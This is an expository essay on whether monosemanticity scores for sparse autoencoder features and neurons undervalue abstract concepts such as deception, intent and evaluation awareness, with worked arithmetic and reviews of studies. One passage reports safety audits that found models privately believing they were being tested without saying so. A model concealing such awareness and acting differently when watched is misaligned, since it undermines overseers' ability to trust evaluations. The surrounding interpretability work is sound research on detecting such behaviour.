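# Are monosemanticity measures biased against abstract safety-relevant concepts?

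## Features, monosemanticity and what makes a concept abstract

Monosemanticity measures score how exclusively a single internal unit of a neural network responds to one concept. Interpretability researchers use these scores to compare methods and to choose units to study further. Many of the concepts that matter most for safety are abstract, such as deception, intent, or a model's awareness that someone is testing it. If abstract concepts tend to score lower than concrete ones, a unit that detects deception well could still get a low score, and researchers might overlook it.

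### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but interpreting the list neuron by neuron often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the standard example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) mentions neurons that fire for both cellphones and rulers. Units like these are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

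The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to many concepts is superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) builds from two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles, so each concept can have its own direction with only a little interference from the others. Each neuron then contributes to many of these directions at once.

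Superposition and polysemanticity are different. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, two neurons represent two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many dimensions as concepts.

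Researchers now disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field, himself included, had misread its founding examples. He blames the illegible late layers of Inception v1 on flaws in its architecture, and he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. This result doesn't show whether each neuron has one function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle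 position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) but not in the neurons.

The dispute matters here because it depends largely on what counts as one concept. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". That could be counted as one job or two. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron that is active both in a passage about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of a Gospel. In both passages it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), even though the inputs look unrelated. When Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they add to the output, they find two unrelated concepts at once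 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make the general point that inputs that look unrelated may share a regularity that becomes visible only once someone understands the computation.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few active items out of a very large stock. Each item is a feature. An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activation vector **x** and computes a strength for every feature:

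$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, it is

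$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and is weighted by λ.

As a toy example, suppose a model has only two activations but represents three concepts: dogs, bridges and lies. Their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, with (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for bridges and (−0.5, −0.87) for lies. A text about a bridge produces the activations (−1, 1.73), which is twice the bridge direction. The first activation would also be −1 for a text that produced twice the lie direction, so it isn't enough to distinguish a bridge from a lie. Now let an SAE have one feature for each direction, with the same weights in the encoder as in the decoder. The encoder computes −1 for dogs, 2 for bridges and −1 for lies. ReLU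 sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder multiplies the bridge direction by 2, which recovers the original activations exactly.

The penalty matters because more than one set of strengths rebuilds the point exactly. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 give the same point as 0, 2 and 0. The penalty is 5λ for the first set and 2λ for the second, so training favours the second, which is also the one a person can read. The toy case also shows the limits of superposition. If a text contains both a bridge and a lie, each with strength 1, the activations are (−1, 0), and the encoder gives each feature a strength of 0.5 instead of 1. Such errors do little harm as long as few concepts occur together.

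Real SAEs are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in 2024. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features failed to capture up to 35% of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

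SAE features are no longer the only candidate for interpretable units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons form as sparse a basis as SAE features do. The same question of bias applies to neurons, since someone still has to judge whether a given neuron stands for one thing.

### Three senses of "abstract"

The concept "animal" is abstract because it is general, covering creatures as different as bees, whales and horses. "Sister" is abstract because it is relational, since a person can be a sister only in relation to someone else. Some concepts are context-dependent, meaning that a single word isn't enough to tell whether they are present. "Bat" in the sense of the flying mammal is a mild case, because the word can also refer to a piece of sports equipment. It is still entirely concrete, so a concept can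 depend on context without being abstract.

Psychologists have studied the relational sense most closely. Gentner and Kurtz (2004), in *Relational Categories*, define a relational category as one whose members share a relational structure but need not share any properties of their own. They contrast these with entity categories such as tulip or camel, whose members resemble one another in many respects. A bridge, for example, is relational because it must connect two things, which may be river banks, generations or ideas. Robbery needs a thief, goods and a victim. They also list betrayal, which is closely related to deception.

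Gentner and Kurtz also gave participants four minutes per category to name as many members as they could. Participants named 23.2 on average for entity categories such as animal, fruit and musical instrument, but only 14.2 for relational ones such as trap, signal and barrier. Independent raters judged the members of relational categories to be less similar to one another. Other people, shown typical members and asked what they had in common, were much less likely to identify the right category when it was relational. One list for "barrier" included walls, fences, poverty and lack of education. A detector that correctly picked out barriers would be active on all four, and a person scoring it by skimming its top examples might well conclude that it was broken.

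This evidence concerns people and English nouns, so it gives a reason to expect trouble with network features but doesn't show that the trouble exists. Being relational may matter more than being general, because "animal" is a general category but was among the entity categories, which had higher similarity overall. However, Gentner and Kurtz conclude that the distinction between entity and relational categories is a continuum. Even a cow is partly relational, since it eats grass and gives milk to farmers. Their experiment counted vehicles as entities, while an earlier study they discuss had counted them as relational.

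Concepts that are abstract in the relational sense also tend to be abstract in the context-dependent sense. In *Relational Categories are More Mutable than Entity Categories*, Asmuth and Gentner (2017) report three experiments on this link and claim that relational terms shift in meaning to fit their context more readily than entity terms do.

Deception relates what someone says to what that person believes. The same sentence, "The cheque is in the post", is a lie if the speaker knows the cheque is still in a drawer and honest if the speaker believes it has been sent. Intent relates an act to the result the agent aims for, so the same shove may be an assault or a rescue. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when it is being tested, whether the model states this or the recognition is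 visible only in its internals. Whether a task is a test depends on the purpose of whoever set it, so an identically worded request to fix a bug can come from a customer or an examiner.

| Concept | General | Relational | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | yes | no | no |
| Sister | no | yes | little |
| Bat (the mammal) | no | no | yes |
| Deception | partly | yes | yes |
| Intent | partly | yes | yes |
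| Evaluation awareness | no | yes | yes |

None of these columns is the same as concreteness as psychologists usually measure it. *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*, by Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, has the largest set of English ratings. More than four thousand people rated words from 1 (abstract, with a meaning that depends on language) to 5 (concrete, something one can experience through the senses or through action), which gave usable averages for 39,954 words and two-word expressions. Some of the ratings fit the senses of "abstract" above. "Conspirator" and "ally", which are both roles in a relation, score 2.37 and 2.61. But "dozen" scores 4.66, and "deafening" scores 1.41, the same as "equality". As Brysbaert and colleagues note, the raters relied on sight and touch even though the instructions asked them to consider all the senses, and the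 ratings correlate negatively with how strongly people experience a word through hearing. The raters also saw each word alone, so the ratings don't measure dependence on context. They can sort words roughly by how perceptible their meanings are, but a low rating does not show that a concept is relational.

### What it would mean for a measure to be biased

A fair test of bias compares a measure's scores for two equally accurate detectors, one for a concrete concept and one for an abstract concept. If the abstract detector regularly scores lower across many such pairs, the measure is biased. A low average score for abstract features would not by itself show bias, because those features might be worse.

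"Equal accuracy" needs some care. Imagine that each detector is active on 95% of the texts that contain its concept and on 2% of the texts that do not. If one concept occurs in a tenth of all texts, about 84% of the texts that activate its detector really contain it. If the other occurs in a hundredth of all texts, the figure is about 32%. The second detector's examples will look like a mess, and they will be one, because two thirds of them are false alarms. Rarity does that and abstraction has nothing to do with it, so a fair comparison has to match the concepts for frequency as well. (Deception is presumably rarer in ordinary text than dogs are.)

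Labels are another difficulty, because a deception detector's accuracy is measured against people's judgements of what is deceptive, and people agree less about abstract cases. Gentner and Kurtz cite a study in which judgements of category membership varied more for relational categories than for entity categories. Some apparent errors by an excellent detector may therefore be disagreements among the people who labelled the texts.

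Whether a monosemanticity score can be biased depends on what it is used to measure. Pach and colleagues define monosemanticity as the similarity between the inputs that activate a neuron. Taken literally, this definition rules out bias, because a neuron that activates on dissimilar inputs is by definition less monosemantic. But hardly anyone wants the score for its own sake, and Pach and colleagues themselves treat high similarity as a sign that a neuron is focused on a single concept. Used this way, the score can be biased against relational concepts, because instances of such a concept may share almost nothing except the relation.

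So a low score can have several causes. Take a feature that carries the label "deception" and scores badly.

- The measure may be biased. The feature is active on a forged invoice, a spy's cover story and a bluff at poker, and inactive on honest counterparts of all three. It does its job well, and the score is low only because invoices, spies and card games have little in common.
- The feature may really mix concepts. It is active on the same three texts and also on bread recipes and tide tables. Then the low score is correct.
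- The SAE may never have learned the concept. The nearest thing it has is a token-level feature, one driven by particular words such as "lie" and "fake", which misses every deception that does not contain them. The model itself may still represent deception, perhaps in the part of its activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
- The label may be wrong. The feature is active whenever one person accuses another of something. As a detector of accusations it is clean, and it looks poor only because someone scored it as a detector of deception.

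Different checks separate these cases. Comparing a feature's activations on pairs of texts that differ only in whether the speaker is honest shows whether the feature tracks deception or something related. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with labelled examples, can detect a concept for which the SAE has no feature. If the probe succeeds where every feature fails, the problem is more likely to lie in the SAE, though the probe may have learned an easier cue that accompanies the label. A feature may also be slightly mixed, slightly mislabelled and scored by a slightly biased measure all at once. This is probably common, and a single score cannot show how much each cause contributes.

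### Three families of scores and what depends on them

Similarity scores, such as the MonoSemanticity score (MS) of Pach and colleagues, measure the average similarity of the inputs that activate a feature. Labelled-concept scores measure how well a feature's activity matches one of a list of concepts that people have labelled in advance. Explanation scores measure how well a reader, usually another language model, can predict where a feature is active from a written description of it. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, gave descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

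For features tied to a fixed set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, Anthropic's researchers had an older measure, which calculated how much likelier those tokens became when the feature was active. Templeton and colleagues dropped it for Claude 3 Sonnet because it did not generalise to more abstract features. Instead, they asked a language model to rate the activating texts. They chose four features with straightforward interpretations so that the ratings would be reliable, and acknowledged that the more abstract features elsewhere in their work were harder to assess quantitatively. As a result, the strongest quantitative evidence was for features such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the evidence for the lying and power-seeking features they also found rested more on reading examples.

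The scores also influence which features researchers use to steer a model, which they do by setting a feature's activity by hand to change the output. Pach and colleagues recommend MS for choosing the neurons to steer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their most strongly activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of what they add to the output. They then used these neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and help auditors find hidden behaviour. Any such procedure is less likely to select a neuron whose top passages look unrelated or whose description is vague, even without a formal score.

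The question matters more because safety audits now look for abstract concepts in a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Tools that translate activations into text revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema reports that Anthropic found internal readouts tying such a belief to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models completely and towards present-day safety work, including monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words.

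Some of this work does not depend on monosemanticity scores. An auditor looking for evaluation awareness starts with the concept and searches for signs of it, and a method that turns activations directly into text need not rank features at all. A biased score would do the most damage where researchers start with a dictionary of millions of features and filter them by a cut-off score. Nobody can read 34 million features by hand, so researchers are unlikely to check those below the cut-off.

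## Scores that compare the examples a feature responds to

To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. A similarity score automates part of this by measuring how alike those inputs are, but it doesn't identify what they share.

### How the MonoSemanticity score works

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced a measure called MS for features of image models, and most later work on such scores builds on it. Computing MS for one feature takes four steps.

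1. A separate network, the image encoder, turns every image in a large and varied set into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pach and colleagues mostly use DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone, without captions.
2. Every pair of images gets a cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
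3. A rescaling maps the feature's weakest activation to 0 and its strongest to 1. The weight of a pair is the product of its two rescaled activations, so a pair counts for much only if the feature is strongly active on both images.
4. MS is the average of all the similarities, using these weights.

In symbols, with $a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ for the similarity of images $n$ and $m$:

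$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula in an early preprint divided by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. With that formula, a feature active on one image in a hundred could never score above 0.0001, because at most one pair in ten thousand would have any weight. But the preprint reports scores as high as 1.00, and the published version repeats them, so the error was probably only in the printed formula. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the sum of the weights.

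MS favors units that are usually off. An ordinary neuron almost always has some activation, so after the rescaling nearly every pair of images contributes to the score. The score is then close to the average similarity of two random images, regardless of which images activate the neuron most strongly. In the preprint's appendix, neurons of the image model CLIP (which learned to match images with captions) have an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004 in any layer. SAE features trained on the same layers average between 0.03 and 0.23. Part of that gap probably reflects how often a unit is off rather than how many concepts it mixes.

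### Why a general concept scores low

As an invented example, suppose a feature is a perfect animal detector, fully active on every photograph of an animal and off on everything else. The photographs cover ten equally common species. Two photographs of the same species have a similarity of 0.8, and two of different species have a similarity of 0.3. A random pair of animal photographs shows the same species one time in ten, so the score is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

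Suppose another feature is active equally often on herons and cacti, and on nothing else. Two herons have a similarity of 0.8, as do two cacti, but a heron and a cactus have a similarity of only 0.1. The feature's score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. This mixed feature scores higher than the perfect animal detector, so a researcher who keeps only features scoring above 0.4 will keep it and discard the animal detector.

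For $k$ equally common kinds of thing, with similarity $w$ within a kind and $c$ across kinds, the score is

$$c + \frac{w - c}{k}$$

The more kinds a concept covers, the closer its score falls to $c$, however accurate the detector is. If the muddled feature took in a third unrelated kind, its score would drop to 0.33, just below the animal detector's, and the reversal would end. MS falls when a feature mixes many unrelated things, but it is much less sensitive to a mixture of two, and less still when one of the two dominates. If nine tenths of the muddled feature's images were herons and one tenth cacti, it would score 0.67.

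Weighting by activation can also raise a feature's score when its responses become more uneven. If the animal detector is five times as active on dogs as on the other nine species, it is a worse animal detector, or at least a more uneven one, but its score rises from 0.35 to 0.39 because pairs of dogs now count for more in the average.

None of this depends on the particular numbers. If the average also includes each image paired with itself, which changes little when a feature is active on many images, then MS is the squared length of an average embedding:

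$$\mathrm{MS} \approx \left\| \frac{\sum_n a_n \mathbf{u}_n}{\sum_n a_n} \right\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1. Averaging arrows that point in different directions gives a short arrow. The average for "animal" is a blend of the averages for the species, and the squared length of a blend is never more than the same blend of the squared lengths. So a perfect on/off detector for a general concept can never score above the average of perfect detectors for its parts, weighted by how common the parts are. It ties with them only if all the parts have the same average embedding. This is bias in the sense defined earlier, equal detection and unequal scores, and it comes from the arithmetic of averaging. (It holds between a concept and its own subdivisions. "Animal" could still outscore some narrow but visually messy concept from elsewhere, such as "repair".)

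### Two tests with known hierarchies

Grandien and colleagues effectively ran a direct test while studying whether SAEs learn hierarchies of concepts, such as "tennis" above "tennis racket". They needed a way to tell which of two features was more general without asking people, so they used MS. They interpreted a lower score as a sign of a more abstract feature.

They checked that reading on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose thousand classes sit in a known hierarchy. They sampled up to 1,000 images per class and set the feature's activation to 1 for images in the class and 0 for the rest. The broader class scored lower than its subclass in 94.01% of pairs.

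This is close to the fair comparison needed to support a claim of bias. Apart from mislabelled photographs, both detectors in every pair are perfect by construction. Rarity isn't a problem either, because a perfect detector has no false alarms to outnumber the correct detections of a rare concept. The other 6% of pairs are consistent with the algebra, which shows that a broad class scores below the average of its subclasses but not necessarily below every one, so an unusually varied subclass can score lower than its parent.

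Grandien and colleagues count the 94% as a success because it supports using the score to measure specificity. But their evaluation also uses the score as its baseline for whether a feature is coherent. These uses conflict, because if a good general feature is supposed to score low, a low score can't count against it without further evidence.

Pach and colleagues have a related result for features that a network learned by itself. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on embeddings of iNaturalist photographs, which show plants, animals and other organisms. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few features must reconstruct the embeddings on their own, as must those few plus the next batch, and so on, which encourages the early features to be broad. The nested sizes matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the data. They took the 16 images that activated each feature most strongly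 and measured how far down the taxonomic tree each pair's nearest shared ancestor lay.

| Nested size | Average depth of shared ancestor | Average MS | Highest MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 69 | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 359 | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 1,536 | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The average score rises fourfold from the broadest level to the narrowest. This suggests bias, but the levels are groups of learned features and do not correspond to biological ranks. Depth also doesn't rise steadily across the levels. The three features at the broadest level have more closely related images than the features at the next level, yet score lower. One possible reason is that depth is calculated from 16 images per feature while MS uses every image, so a feature whose top 16 images are closely related may still be weakly active on almost anything. Nobody measured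 how accurately these features detect their concepts, so this evidence for bias is much weaker than the ImageNet result.

The preference for narrow features could also affect how people build SAEs. Pach and colleagues varied how many features could be active on each image, and the average MS was 0.37 with one feature, 0.16 with twenty and 0.07 with fifty. Someone tuning an SAE for MS alone would therefore have chosen one feature per image. But a photograph of a dog could then activate the dog feature or the animal feature, not both, which leaves little room for general concepts alongside specific ones. Pach and colleagues chose twenty because the SAE then accounted for 67% of the variance in the activations, compared with only 31% with one.

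### What the user study tested

The main evidence that MS matches human judgement is a study on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Pach and colleagues showed 71 people a total of 1,000 pairs of image grids, each grid holding the 16 images that most strongly activated one neuron or SAE feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. In the published version, that answer matched MS in 82.8% of cases (the preprint's main text has 79%). Agreement was 56.6%, barely above chance, where the two MS scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% where they differed by more than 0.8.

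The headline figure gives equal weight to small and large gaps in score, but large gaps are unusual in practice. In a typical SAE from the study, scores had a standard deviation of about 0.17 to 0.19, so two features picked at random would differ by about 0.2. For gaps of that size, people agreed with MS 66% to 71% of the time.

The agreement rate hardly matters for the question of bias, though. Participants answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same ..." Suppose one grid shows 16 koalas and the other shows 16 different animals. People will pick the koalas, and MS is also higher for the koalas, so this counts as agreement. But both features may be perfect detectors, one of koalas and one of animals, and participants couldn't answer that the grids were equally focused, one on a narrower thing and the other on a broader one. If people and MS both favor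 visual similarity, asking people about visual similarity can't reveal that bias.

The study does support a more modest claim, which Pach and colleagues also make, that MS agrees well with how people perceive similarity. Their released data have the same limitation, so a good result on this benchmark would show only that a new score also tracks perceived similarity.

A better test would be to show people both images that activate the feature and images that don't, and ask for a rule that separates them. People might still miss relational concepts, given that Gentner and Kurtz's participants could seldom identify a relational category from its typical members.

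### Low scores that features deserve

Grandien and colleagues tested H-SAE, an SAE design with a built-in hierarchy of 361 parent features, each with 16 children. In nearly every pair, the child scored lower than the parent. If a low score meant that a feature was abstract, the children would be more abstract than their parents, but they are supposed to be more specific. This result is evidence against the idea that low-scoring features are mostly misunderstood abstractions.

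These features had low scores because they were bad features. Grandien and colleagues looked at the images and found that one parent feature covered the environment and its pollution, and another covered kitchens and living rooms. Both parents were reasonably coherent, but their child features had no clear connection to them, and the top images of some children had nothing recognisable in common.

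The score alone could not reveal this. A feature that activates equally on every image scores exactly the average similarity of two random images, and features that respond at random score about the same. The more general a concept is, the closer its score falls to that level. Grandien and colleagues interpret scores around the random level as a sign that a different design, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, mostly learns abstract features. They may be right, but the H-SAE case shows that junk features can produce the same scores.

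Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trained 18 SAEs on each of three image models, then trained a classifier on each SAE's features to recognize 100 classes of object. They switched off the feature that mattered most for a class and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. Accuracy fell more in SAEs with higher average MS, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88 depending on the image model. A high average score therefore tends to mean that single features correspond to single classes. However, the classes were concrete and fairly narrow, the kind on which MS ought to do well. The correlations also compare whole SAEs, so they can't show whether MS ranks features correctly within one.

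### How the embedding model changes the score

MS depends on a second network, an encoder used to measure how similar images are. In some encoders, all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images are scored as similar. Filus and Pokuciński found an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model that combines images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2. MS was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the SAE features came from. The gap is larger in Pach and colleagues' own tables, where the same CLIP neurons average about 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and about 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP.

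Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for two models that process video and found that the scores depended on which embeddings they used to measure similarity. With each model's own embeddings, features of VideoMAE, which was trained on video, scored about 0.97, and features of DINOv2 scored between 0.32 and 0.37. With CLIP embeddings for both, every SAE scored between 0.66 and 0.69. Dokme and Vishwanath do not treat CLIP as a neutral standard, and they conclude that scores are comparable within one model but not across models.

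Changing the encoder affects rankings less than absolute scores. In the video study, the SAE variants that scored highest under a model's own embeddings also scored highest under CLIP. In Pach and colleagues' user study, people agreed with MS about equally often whether the encoder was CLIP or DINOv2. A cut-off score is therefore interpretable only if the encoder is named, but a ranking made with one encoder is unlikely to result from that choice alone.

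That stability doesn't remove the bias, because any encoder that places two dogs closer together than a dog and a whale will produce it. The encoder does affect the size of the bias, since it determines how similar examples of different kinds are. It can also hide a mixture of meanings. Grandien and colleagues found a CLIP-based feature for "pool" that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. They attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which pulls together images that share a word. With CLIP as the encoder, a feature that responds to different meanings of the same word could therefore score too high.

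### Scores without an embedding model

Filus and Pokuciński propose a replacement that needs no encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score measures latent activation coherence, meaning how far the images that activate one feature also activate the same *other* features. For each image they list the features whose activation is above that feature's average in the training data. They then sample up to 1,000 pairs of images that activate the feature under test, and for each pair divide the number of features on both lists by the number on either:

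$$J(B_1, B_2) = \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|}$$

The score is the average over the sampled pairs. The idea is that a feature for bird wings will usually be active with features for beaks and feathers, while a feature that mixes concepts will be active with a more varied set of features.

In an invented example, two photographs of birds might activate "wings, beak, feathers, sky" and "wings, beak, feathers, branch". They share three features out of five, so the score is 0.6. An animal detector would be active on both a dog ("animal, fur, collar, grass") and a whale ("animal, fin, sea, spray"), which share one feature out of seven, so the score is 0.14. This score doesn't use an encoder, but a general concept still scores low, now because it appears in many different settings. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score especially for natural images, where concepts tend to come with a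 regular context.

The new score seems better at detecting some features that mix concepts. In one SAE trained on DINOv3, one feature responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to animals, textures, boats and food. MS gave both about 0.3 and ranked the four-way mixture higher. The new score correctly ranked the four-way mixture lower, at 0.05 compared with 0.12.

The rest of the validation is less helpful as evidence about abstraction. The new score correlates with MS, strongly for SAEs trained on DINOv3 (above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases) and from 0.22 to 0.90 for those trained on CLIP. It also falls as the embeddings of a feature's images become more spread out, with correlations often stronger than −0.9. But spread is nearly the same measure as MS with the direction reversed, since the variance of embeddings of length 1 is 1 minus the squared length of their average. A perfect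 animal detector has a wide spread because animals vary. Neither comparison could show that the new score treats general concepts fairly, and Filus and Pokuciński did not test the score on a known hierarchy.

*CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that make decisions through a layer of concepts (concept bottleneck models), warns that coherence is not enough for monosemanticity, since a visually stable concept can still combine several meanings. Instead of averaging, its Visual Polysemanticity Score depends on how many visual modes, or groups of look-alike patches, a unit's top examples form. This should detect a unit that responds to both herons and cacti, but the examples for a unit that responds to ten species would also form ten groups, and the score has no obvious way to tell whether groups belong to one category or are unrelated. The results depend on a threshold for how distinct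 the groups must be. At strict settings, every model in the benchmark came out as monosemantic, while at looser settings several became strongly polysemantic.

None of these scores can credit examples for sharing an idea unless the examples are also measured as similar. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which analyses directions inside CLIP, instead has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how far a list of short concepts points to a single theme. Under its instructions, the theme can be explicit or abstract, and the model should look for indirect relationships. Given "wall, fence, poverty, lack of education", the model could identify the theme as "barrier" and give a high score, whereas the average similarity would be low. It might still give broad themes lower scores, because the scale reserves 3 for a "vague or mixed theme" and 5 for one unambiguous meaning.

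Another remedy is to compare a feature's examples with inputs that don't activate it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) includes an intruder test, in which the scorer has to spot the one example that doesn't activate the feature. For example, a teapot is easy to spot among a dog, a bee, a whale and a horse, even though the animals are not much alike.

### From animals to deception

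None of these studies scored a feature for deception, intent or evaluation awareness. The ImageNet and iNaturalist results concern images, and the concepts are abstract only in the sense of being general. Pach and colleagues list a version for text as future work, along with the relation between broad and specialised concepts. They point out that an image, unlike a word, can activate a feature without any surrounding context.

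Some similarity scores exist for language models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes the tokens most strongly tied to a feature through its effect on the model's output and averages the cosine similarities of their embeddings. A companion measure compares the tokens' spelling. It gives "deceive" and "deceived" a similarity of 0.875, because they differ by one letter in eight, and "lie" and "bluff" only 0.2. A feature that promotes different words in different kinds of deceit would therefore score lower on spelling than one that promotes forms of a single word, even if it responded only to deceit. Both measures compare what a feature promotes rather than what activates it, so they are related to MS but not direct adaptations of it.

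The video study comes closest to testing a relational concept. Its clips carry labels such as "Pushing [something] from left to right", where the object can be anything, so clips with the same label are alike in what happens between a hand and an object. Dokme and Vishwanath counted how many of a feature's top eight clips shared the most common label. The average was 1.36 in a standard SAE and 1.60 in an SAE trained to keep its features steady from frame to frame. The second SAE's features therefore followed actions slightly better, yet its MS was lower (0.337 against 0.359), as a bias against relational concepts would predict. However, a third SAE, trained to be consistent across neighbouring patches of the image, scored higher than both on label agreement (1.74) and MS (0.375). All three averages were below two clips in eight, so the features did not follow actions closely, and differences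 this small are weak evidence.

The arithmetic suggests that the problem is worse for deception than for animals. Different species look somewhat alike, so images of them are more similar than unrelated images. But to an encoder that mostly registers topic, texts about different kinds of deception may be no more alike than texts chosen at random. Suppose a perfect detector covers twenty kinds of deception, with a similarity of 0.8 within each kind and 0.1 across them, the same as for unrelated texts. It scores 0.135, no higher than a feature that responds to twenty unrelated topics. A text encoder that represented deceit as well as topic would raise the detector's score above the other feature's, but these studies don't measure how far current encoders represent deceit.

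## Scores that match features to a list of labelled concepts

Similarity scores are too low for features that represent general concepts, such as "animal", because the examples can look as different as a bee and a whale. Labels remove this problem. If people have marked which photographs show animals, a feature that is active on exactly those photographs matches the label perfectly, however varied the photographs are.

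To compute a labelled-concept score, researchers choose a list of concepts and collect inputs labelled for each one. For each concept, they find the feature that best separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, and measure how well it separates them. Some scores also measure exclusiveness, meaning how much worse the other features are at separating the same inputs. Filus and Pokuciński name the need for labels as the main limitation of such scores. It causes two problems for abstract concepts. A feature gets no credit if its concept is missing from the list, and if the labels are disputed or mistaken, even a feature that tracks the concept perfectly can't get a perfect score.

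### Early lists and the datasets behind them

The early lists were very concrete. For Network Dissection (2017), Bau and colleagues gathered images in which people had labelled scenes, objects, parts, textures, materials and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They compared the labelled regions with the regions where a unit was most active, using intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in either. This works for lamps and the colour red, but it can't work for a betrayal because nobody could say which pixels to mark.

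In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors and a method called TCAV, which let users define any concept they have examples of. For stripes, a user supplies photographs of stripes and a set of random photographs, and a linear classifier learns to tell their activations apart. The direction that separates them is the concept activation vector. TCAV then reports the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". A user could do the same for betrayal by supplying examples of it. But the method creates the direction from the labels, so it doesn't show whether any existing neuron or SAE feature represents the concept.

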